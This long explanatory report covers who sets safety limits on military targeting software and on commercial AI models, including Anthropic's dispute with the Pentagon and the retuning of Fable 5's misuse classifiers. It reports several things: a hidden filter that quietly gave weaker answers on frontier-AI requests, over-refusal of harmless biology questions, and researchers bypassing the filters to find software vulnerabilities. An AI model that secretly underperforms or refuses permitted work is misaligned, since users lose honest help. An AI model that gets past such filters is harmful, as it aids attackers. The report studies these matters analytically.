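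Meta plans to appeal, and its chief legal officer called the case an attempt to impose "a tax on speech", according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). Its lawyers also objected that the jury never found that any New Mexican had heard the statements or suffered from them, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

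At the Oakland trial, the states also revealed that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before Mosseri saw it, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". Mosseri testified that "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. If his account is right, then because of the threat of lawsuits, the head of Instagram knew less about the dangers to teenagers than his staff did.

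## Who sets the limits on military targeting software?

An army usually sets its own safety filter, and a loose one gives it more targets sooner, though no profit. A name or building in a database goes through several checks before a strike, and any of them can stop the strike.

| Check | What it should stop | How it can loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A strike on someone with weak links to the enemy | Commanders lower the threshold or widen the definition of a fighter |
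| No-strike list | A strike on a school or hospital | Nobody updates the entries |
| Human review | A strike based on a wrong score or an old record | Reviewers get less time for each target |
| Permitted civilian toll | A strike likely to kill more bystanders than the limit | Commanders raise the limit, or planners undercount the people inside |
| Legal review | An unlawful strike | The army removes lawyers or stops asking them |

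In military targeting, a false negative is a strike that wrongly kills civilians, and a false positive is a lawful strike that the filter stops. A false positive can also lead to deaths, for instance when a rocket crew survives to fire again. As in advertising, most complaints come from the people the filter blocks, who here are commanders.

International law restricts all of these settings but sets no numerical limits. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It also forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Israel and the United States never ratified the Protocol, though both accept that they must distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. Commanders are the first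 to judge how much doubt is too much and how many civilian deaths are excessive.

### How officers described Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) gives the most detailed account of an army changing these settings. It is an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into the Israeli program that scores people in Gaza. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. All six were anonymous, so readers cannot check their positions or motives.

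According to the officers, the army began to rely on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. If the 10% error rate also applied to the list at its peak of about 37,000 people, it contained some 3,700 who should not have been on it. (They were potential targets, and the army did not strike them all.)

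Checking a random sample was the right way to start, and it is more than Meta appears to have done for the scam ads it let through. But an average of 90% doesn't show how doubtful the weakest cases were. If half of the marked people were 99% likely to be militants and the other half 81%, the average would still be 90%, and the people nearest the threshold would be the most likely to be killed by mistake. The sample also measured accuracy only at the threshold and definition in use at the time.

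One officer said of the targeting program Lavender that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", while superiors shouted at the staff to bring them more. By this account, the demand for targets determined how many people the filter let through, much as Meta's revenue guardrail limited how many fraudsters its team could stop. Another source objected that the team training Lavender had included civil defence workers among its examples of Hamas operatives. A program trained on such examples will give high scores to similar people, and raising the threshold may not remove them.

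Human review could have caught some of these mistakes, but officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, since the militants' armed wings had no women, but it would not show that a man was a policeman or had acquired a militant's old phone.

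The limit on civilian deaths probably mattered more than the score. The officers said that, in a strike on a junior militant, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 expected civilian deaths, whereas before the war it had accepted none. For a senior commander, it approved more than 100 several times. The army often struck militants at home, where their families were, using another program that signalled when a target had arrived.

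Suppose the army carries out ten strikes on supposed junior militants, each killing the maximum of 20 bystanders allowed. With a 10% error rate, the strikes kill nine militants, one man Lavender misidentified and 200 bystanders. A perfect classifier would save that man and, if the army then cancelled the strike on him, 20 bystanders. The other 180 would still die, so the software's accuracy was only part of the problem. These figures show the most deaths the policy would allow, not an estimate of actual deaths, because many real strikes killed fewer people than the limit.

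The limit also depended on an accurate count of the people inside. Sources said that for junior targets the army estimated this with a formula. If half of a neighbourhood's residents seemed to have left, the software counted a house that normally held ten people as holding five. Even if that average is right for the neighbourhood, it can badly undercount a house where relatives have taken shelter. The army also stopped checking whom it had killed in most strikes on junior militants, so it had little chance of discovering such errors.

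### The army's denial and later evidence

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said an analyst must independently verify each target. It also said it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

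These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require independent verification while its officers, under pressure to produce targets, spend 20 seconds on it. A record of each threshold and each review, including how long it took, would settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published one.

Later reporting supported the officers' account of the civilian toll. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (The New York Times, December 2024) drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It described an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, but said that it still followed the law. The newspaper also reported that the army later halved the limit for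 some low-ranking targets, amid international criticism and a shortage of munitions, so the army could evidently tighten the limit when a loose one caused it problems.

Lawyers disagree less about Lavender itself than about how officers used it. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that such systems are not unlawful in themselves and that their lawfulness depends on how people use them. Human Rights Watch warned in its *Questions and Answers* on Israel's digital tools in Gaza (September 2024) that relying on these tools could lead to unlawful attacks. Both views are compatible with the officers' evidence. A careful analyst using a program that suggests names may well make fewer mistakes than an exhausted analyst without one. The same program becomes much more dangerous if the army treats its suggestions as decisions.

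### How the Pentagon lost its reviewers

The US military had been building a separate check. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to prevent and investigate civilian deaths, and Congress required it to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past mistakes and train commanders. The department's internal watchdog published an evaluation of the results in May 2026 (Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, 2026).

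By February 2025, the department had mostly met seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly met the other four. That month, the acting head of policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed major changes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision on them by April 2026. In the meantime, the department stopped funding a database of civilian harm that was due to open in October 2025, the steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the specialists left or moved to other work.

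An official at one regional command told the inspectors that the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff by March 2025, a month after the proposals. Another official didn't want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. This resembles the drift that can loosen a filter without anyone deciding to loosen it, except that here subordinates knew what their superiors had proposed, and some acted as if the proposals had been approved.

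About 200 people worked on civilian protection across the whole Pentagon before the cuts and fewer than 40 afterwards, according to press accounts. The Center alone once had 40 civilian staff, according to The Intercept (2026). Wes Bryant, formerly the Center's chief of harm assessments, said the remaining employees no longer had any oversight of operations. Hegseth also fired the military's top lawyers, who advise commanders on the laws of war, as The Intercept noted in August. He had said in 2025 that he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks", and later called for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality".

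Some of the plan's problems predated the cuts. Fifteen parts of the department reported difficulty hiring qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions. But the Inspector General found that the department now lacked many of the people and tools it needed to follow its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires. A defender of the cuts could reply that commanders have legal duties with or without a special centre, and that a plan with 133 actions may produce more paperwork than protection. The under secretary for policy partly agreed with the Inspector General's recommendations but saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law.

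The military had its own reasons to keep the reviewers. According to its law-of-war manual, harming civilians works against the mission, and command officials told the inspectors that the cuts reduced the forces' readiness and increased the risk to missions. A strict filter can therefore serve an army as a whole while frustrating those in it who want faster strikes.

Critics have also questioned the watchdog's independence from the administration. Just Security, a journal on national security law, pointed out that the administration had dismissed the previous inspector general and had ties to his successor. Bryant called the evaluation a "whitewash", The Intercept reported. If the office leans towards the administration, it is more likely to understate the damage than to invent it, which makes its criticisms more credible.

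### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) put the number of children killed at about 120. Iranian officials gave totals of about 165 to 175, including adults. The counts also changed as rescuers searched the site, and no independent investigators have published a full list of the dead.

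The US military was working unusually fast. Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to find and organise targets, helped it strike more than 1,000 in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, although planners can prepare many targets long before a war. According to press accounts of a preliminary military inquiry, the school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base, and the target records were out of date. Newsweek's account also mentions ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

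On one view, the fault lay with whoever failed to correct a record, not with the software, since planners using only paper maps could have chosen the same building. Palantir says there is no evidence that its system was to blame, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). If the reported cause is right, a more accurate classifier might not have helped, because it would have used the same outdated record.

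But reviewers are there to catch old records. Recent satellite images of the building, or a search for its name, could have shown that it was a school and belonged on the no-strike list. Blaming people instead of AI therefore strengthens the case for reviewers, especially when software lets an army strike faster than it can check its targets.

It does not prove that the staff cuts caused the deaths. Much of the lost staff's work was on training and policy, and nobody has shown that one of them would have examined this building. Even if all 200 had spent an eight-hour shift reviewing that day's targets, they would have had only about an hour and a half for each, compared with 19 minutes for a staff of 40. The cuts made this kind of mistake harder to catch, but it is unknown whether the old staff would have caught this one.

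They also made such mistakes harder to confirm afterwards. On the day the Inspector General's evaluation came out in May, the commander of the war said publicly that the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The defunded database could have helped corroborate those reports.

### A supplier's limits

Armies increasingly buy AI from companies whose models come with their own rules. A supplier's filter could in principle make up for a weak one in the army, because the supplier doesn't need the targets. But the supplier wants the contract, which may give it a reason to make its own filter more permissive.

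Anthropic's Claude was the main test of who sets these limits in 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. National security agencies had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. It had fewer restrictions than the commercial version and permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

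The two prohibitions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see what the military asked the model. Claude Gov had a monitor that recorded risk scores, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. A supplier in that position can refuse to sell, but it can't tell whether the customer is keeping to the terms. News reports said that Maven was running Claude at the time of the Minab strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

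In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, suppliers could not negotiate their own exceptions unless the Pentagon changed its policy.

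Amodei gave a different reason for each prohibition. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still harmful. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns understandable but set a three-day deadline. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. He might instead use emergency powers to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which became formal the following week.

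Anthropic said the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The case is therefore an exception to the rule that builders loosen a filter when doing so is profitable. The company may have expected some commercial benefit, since a reputation for caution attracts some customers and employees, and a Pentagon memorandum accused it of using the negotiations for publicity. But refusing was an expensive way to get publicity, and the company had already given up most of its other restrictions.

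### Should a company have a say?

The Pentagon's main argument was about democracy. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a government that fights a war badly, but they have no such power over a company's board. If every supplier of an important component could forbid some lawful missions, a handful of private companies would be making military policy, and their restrictions might not always be humane.

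Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty. The Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to request an exception. Few commanders would want to make that call during an attack. According to Lawfare, the government also argued that guardrails a supplier had not disclosed could endanger civilians as well as troops.

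In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted it. A refusal that is a nuisance when analysing a disease outbreak could be a disaster during a missile attack. The incident supports the Pentagon's demand to test a model thoroughly before relying on it, but it is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for customers like the Pentagon.

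The democratic argument would be stronger if Congress had set the limits in detail. Instead, the "any lawful use" clause gives most of the control over the filter to the Pentagon, which wants the targets. The Pentagon's own lawyers interpret much of the law, and its rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons is a directive that it can rewrite. It had also removed senior lawyers and civilian-protection staff, and its Inspector General doubted that it was complying with the law on civilian harm.

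A supplier is not necessarily a good party to set the limits. Anthropic could not see how the military used its model, and a different company might drop its prohibitions for a larger contract. Companies are better placed to judge whether their product is reliable enough for a task than whether a government should be allowed to do it. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly on grounds of reliability and to surveillance mostly on grounds of what a government should be allowed to do, so the Pentagon's argument has more force against the surveillance objection. Congress could settle both issues by writing the limits into law.

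### What OpenAI agreed to

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 2026), OpenAI described a contract for all lawful purposes. It also said it would not support mass domestic surveillance or the direction of autonomous weapons. To enforce this, OpenAI said it would keep control of its "safety stack", the classifiers and other technical safeguards around its models, and run the models in its own cloud with cleared employees involved.

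| | Claude Gov under Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Those in the usage policy, which barred two outright | All lawful purposes, with references to existing law and policy on weapons and surveillance |
| Who controls the running model | The military or its contractors | OpenAI |
| Supplier's means of stopping a use | Contract terms, and whatever caution training has given the model | Its safety stack, plus contract terms |

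OpenAI's technical position looks stronger because a company that runs the model can block a request, but its legal position looks weaker because the military can object that the request was lawful and that the contract allows it. Which matters more will depend on what happens when the two sides disagree, and outsiders may never hear about it. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He runs a direct competitor and had just lost the customer, which is reason to discount his opinion somewhat, but he was right to ask what the safeguards would actually stop.

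The arrangement is also somewhat inconsistent with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter its model in the middle of an operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not change a Claude model or shut it down once the military had it. The military also tested each new model before using it. A supplier that runs its model in its own cloud has more power to interrupt an operation. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement from OpenAI, which suggests that its dispute with Anthropic was at least partly about who had the final say in the contract.

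### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government had punished the company for its public criticism | Weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility |
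| Effect | Struck down one designation and the wider bans | Left the other designation in force |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but she objected to the punishment that went beyond that choice. She also doubted that the fear of sabotage was real. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here". The government later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic.

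The majority in Washington gave more weight to what could go wrong in battle. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail. The court found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

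Because the second designation stands, Anthropic still can't get new Pentagon contracts, and military contractors can't use it as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Civilian agencies may still buy from it. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

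Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the decision survives, a supplier that insists on a stricter filter may lose both the sale and the business of every contractor that wants its product for military work. In the threshold formula, that penalty has the same effect as a higher profit margin on permissive use, and it applies even to a company willing to give up the original contract.

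## Do AI labs loosen their misuse filters under commercial pressure?

An AI lab's ordinary customers can go to a rival when its model won't debug their code, though they can't blacklist the lab as the Pentagon did Anthropic. Most public evidence on how a lab responds to these customers comes from Anthropic, which launched Claude Fable 5 with unusually strict filters in June 2026 and changed them several times over the next three months.

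### How a lab's misuse filter works

A lab usually begins by training the model to decline dangerous requests. It then adds classifiers that check both the user's request and the model's answer. The lab may also store conversations temporarily and search them for attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests.

When one of Fable 5's classifiers fires, a less capable model answers instead. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users about each switch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). A harmless user who is wrongly flagged loses less from this fallback than from a refusal, so the lab can justify a stricter filter.

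Anthropic also sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the classifier gains little, because they reach only the harmless requests inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

Some professionals need what the filter withholds, since a security engineer looks for the same weaknesses as an attacker. Anthropic offers them Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer filters. At first, only members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, could use it. By September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described two programmes for vetted users, one for security teams and one for life scientists. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic has since expanded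 the programme for security teams.

Vetted access is an exemption list, like the one that protected Meta's advertising partners. It is easier to defend if the lab admits people because of their profession rather than because they spend a lot. It can also reduce the pressure to loosen the general filter, because a strict filter does less harm to legitimate work once professionals have another way to get the model's help.

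### What the filters cost and how well they resist attack

Classifiers use computing power and annoy customers, so a lab has two commercial reasons to want less of them. Anthropic has reduced both problems since its first system, which Sharma and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer design in which a check that needs little computing power screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Understanding AI's newsletter article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, which draws on two of Anthropic's papers, says the current system catches bad prompts more reliably and costs far less to run.

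| System | Effect on ordinary use | Extra computing | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifiers, early 2025 | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% | 4.4% of machine-written attacks succeeded, down from 86% |
| Newer design, January 2026 | 0.05% of traffic refused | About 1% | No universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | No figure at launch | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a public bounty |

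A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past the filter on a whole class of requests. Fable 5 looks much worse for users than the earlier systems partly because its figure counts sessions, which can contain many requests. A filter that fired on one request in a thousand would interrupt about 5% of 50-request sessions.

The results of attack tests depend on who is attacking. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful cyber requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known techniques, which are the easiest for a lab to prepare for. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, although the bounty hunters had not found one in 1,000 hours.

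An early prototype of Anthropic's first classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by invited testers, but it refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In February 2025, the company opened a more usable version to the public as a challenge. Within about a week, four participants had beaten all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The comparison is not exact because more people took part in the public challenge, but the results fit the usual tradeoff between refusing harmless requests and allowing harmful ones.

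### Giraffes and protein

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, just over a week after confidentially filing for its stock-market listing, as Goldman reported. In April it had restricted models of this class to selected partners because they were so good at hacking. Only the misuse filters made a general release possible. At launch, Anthropic admitted that the filters were "still stricter than would be ideal" and said it would reduce false positives as quickly as it could. It had therefore planned the later loosening before any customers complained.

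Users quickly complained about the filters. Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to the weaker model on 10 June, though the same question soon got a normal answer. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, reported that the filter fired at the start of nearly every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello!", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. He said the model switched silently, although Anthropic had promised to tell users. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, thought the filters were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

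An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic set, 15 in each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

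Fable 5 blocked 36% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions could still be right, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. A student revising for a biology exam faced a much stricter filter than the average user. In this test, a blocked question produced an error message and no answer from the weaker model.

Fifteen questions per subject are too few for precise rates, and the test included no dangerous requests, so it measured only how often the classifier blocks harmless requests, not how often it misses dangerous ones. But the classifier blocked a question about natural selection in giraffes, and it blocked school biology more often than virology, so it does not separate harmless from dangerous requests very well. Anthropic could therefore remove many false positives without letting more dangerous requests through.

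### The restriction that users could not see

A different filter caused more anger, although it affected far fewer people. On page 13 of the 319-page document that accompanied the model, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces a passage in which the company says it did this because it was concerned about accelerating the overall pace of AI development.

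The share of traffic involved, three requests in 10,000, is a poor guide to the effect on competition, because few people build frontier models and many of those who do compete with Anthropic. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a non-profit research group, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

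Anthropic apologised on 10 June and said that flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8. In a statement, it told developers that people can probe a visible filter to find its limits, so it needs time to make the filter robust. A hidden filter can be narrower and cause very few false positives. That is a technical advantage, but it is hard to check because users can't report mistakes they don't know about.

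Anthropic did not loosen this filter in response to the protest. It added a notice for users and warned that they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The episode also left unclear whether the company had wanted to slow down AI development or its rivals, since the restriction would have slowed both.

### The government intervenes

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

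Anthropic answered that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In its view, the researchers had only reached routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

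Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Coding is one of the model's main uses, so this was a commercial sacrifice. But government action had left Anthropic unable to sell the model for more than two weeks. A stricter filter was probably the quickest way to get it back on the market, so strictness was the profitable choice for that short time.

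The order was crude because it led Anthropic to cut off every harmless user to stop a few attackers. If the company's tests were right, those attackers could have got the same help from older models.

### Did the later retunings let more misuse through?

After Fable 5 went back on sale, Anthropic made its filters less intrusive twice, first in biology and then in cybersecurity. The published figures cover harmless requests in much more detail than dangerous ones.

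| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on users | Evidence on dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | New cyber classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged | Blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | Biology fallbacks down about 85% | Still "generally" fires |
| September | New cyber classifier and rules | Cyber interventions down about 60% | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak |

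A fall in interruptions doesn't show whether a classifier still catches dangerous questions. Suppose that 100,000 biology questions include 100 dangerous ones. The old classifier stops 99 of the dangerous questions and 20,000 harmless ones, while a new classifier stops only 3,000 harmless ones. If the new classifier still catches 99 dangerous questions, total interruptions fall by 84.6%. If it catches only 90, interruptions also fall by 84.6%, but ten dangerous questions get through instead of one.

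A lab could show whether it had loosened its filter by running the old and new classifiers on the same fixed sets of dangerous and harmless requests and publishing all four error rates. The test would not need to be very large. If a classifier caught all 300 dangerous requests in a test, its miss rate on requests of that kind would very probably be below 1%. The lab would also need to repeat the test with requests that skilled testers had disguised, since serious attackers are unlikely to ask plainly. It could publish the results without publishing the requests.

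The indirect evidence on the August change is fairly reassuring. Anthropic consulted inside and outside experts on the new rules, and it continued to send questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. The original filter had blocked so many schoolbook questions that allowing them could plausibly account for most of the 85%. But the miss rate is still unknown, and even a small rise would matter in a field where one successful misuse could be a catastrophe.

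The September change loosened the filter partly by narrowing what counts as misuse. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it began letting the general model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Requests that the filter used to block now pass, and they no longer count as misses. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, when the government considered the results serious enough to restrict the model.

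Anthropic had called this ordinary defensive work at the time, so it was at least consistent. Defenders need to find weaknesses before attackers do, and the old rule made them use a worse tool. But Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5, so comparisons with older models are less reassuring. Anthropic said in Fable 5.1's system card that it had chosen a wider safety margin for this reason, and that the filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another of its models.

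Anthropic's wording makes the size of the improvement hard to judge. It describes the 60% in one place as a fall in false positives and in another as a fall in interventions, which would include any correct ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) noted that by "improved" safeguards Anthropic meant that users would be less likely to trigger them, a standard that a filter could meet by never intervening.

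Anthropic also made a concession to customers on data retention. In June, it had required 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to detect attacks that operate across many requests. In September, it announced that business customers will instead keep the data on their own cloud systems and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until the new arrangement is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention.

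Banks and healthcare companies can have good reasons to keep their data to themselves, and they are unlikely attackers. Anthropic developed the replacement with more than 100 customers and says it will prevent misuse just as well. But the company dropped a safeguard for some customers before its replacement was available, and it listed data retention among the complaints it was addressing. Of all the changes to Fable, this is the clearest case of Anthropic dropping a safeguard in response to commercial demand.

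### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Labs also publish policies on which safeguards they will have in place before they release a dangerous model. Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its safeguards were not adequate for a model's abilities. In February 2026, the company replaced this with a version that makes recommendations for the whole industry, for example that developers whose models reach certain levels of capability should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic says it will strive to advance these recommendations but does not commit to following them on its own.

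Competition was openly part of the reason for the change. A spokeswoman said that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, while safety had made little progress at the federal level. According to TBPN Digest's summary of press coverage, *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026), the new policy essentially lets Anthropic release a model it considers dangerous if competitors have already released comparable ones.

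The old policy was also flawed, because it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher level of danger. Doing so would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A promise that is easier to keep may produce more honest measurements. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the revision, argues that a safeguard can influence regulation once it is common in the industry, even if no company's commitment is ironclad.

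OpenAI had adopted a similar clause in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Both companies have a point, because blocking an attacker prevents less harm if he can get the same help from another model, and the best threshold is then looser. But this holds only if the other model is as capable, as easy to use and likely to stay available. If every lab adopts such a clause, the least careful lab can lower the standard for all the others, and each of the others can truthfully say it did not lower its standard first.

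A company can also loosen a promise through how it interprets the wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its safety framework required at that risk level, and had broken a California law that holds labs to their published frameworks. Those safeguards were meant to stop the model from acting deceptively or against instructions, not to stop customers from misusing it. OpenAI had added other protections against misuse, including sending suspicious requests to an older model.

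OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe this one could. OpenAI may have meant this when it wrote the rule, but it was interpreting its own rule at a time when it wanted to release the model, and it chose the reading that allowed the release.

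### The November pause

In a counterexample from late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei adds that the pause delayed some launches.

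Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this decision concerned security and alignment more broadly and that no specific incident prompted it. The pause on releases is better evidence about filters, because Anthropic attributed it to the classifiers and put off sales until they improved.

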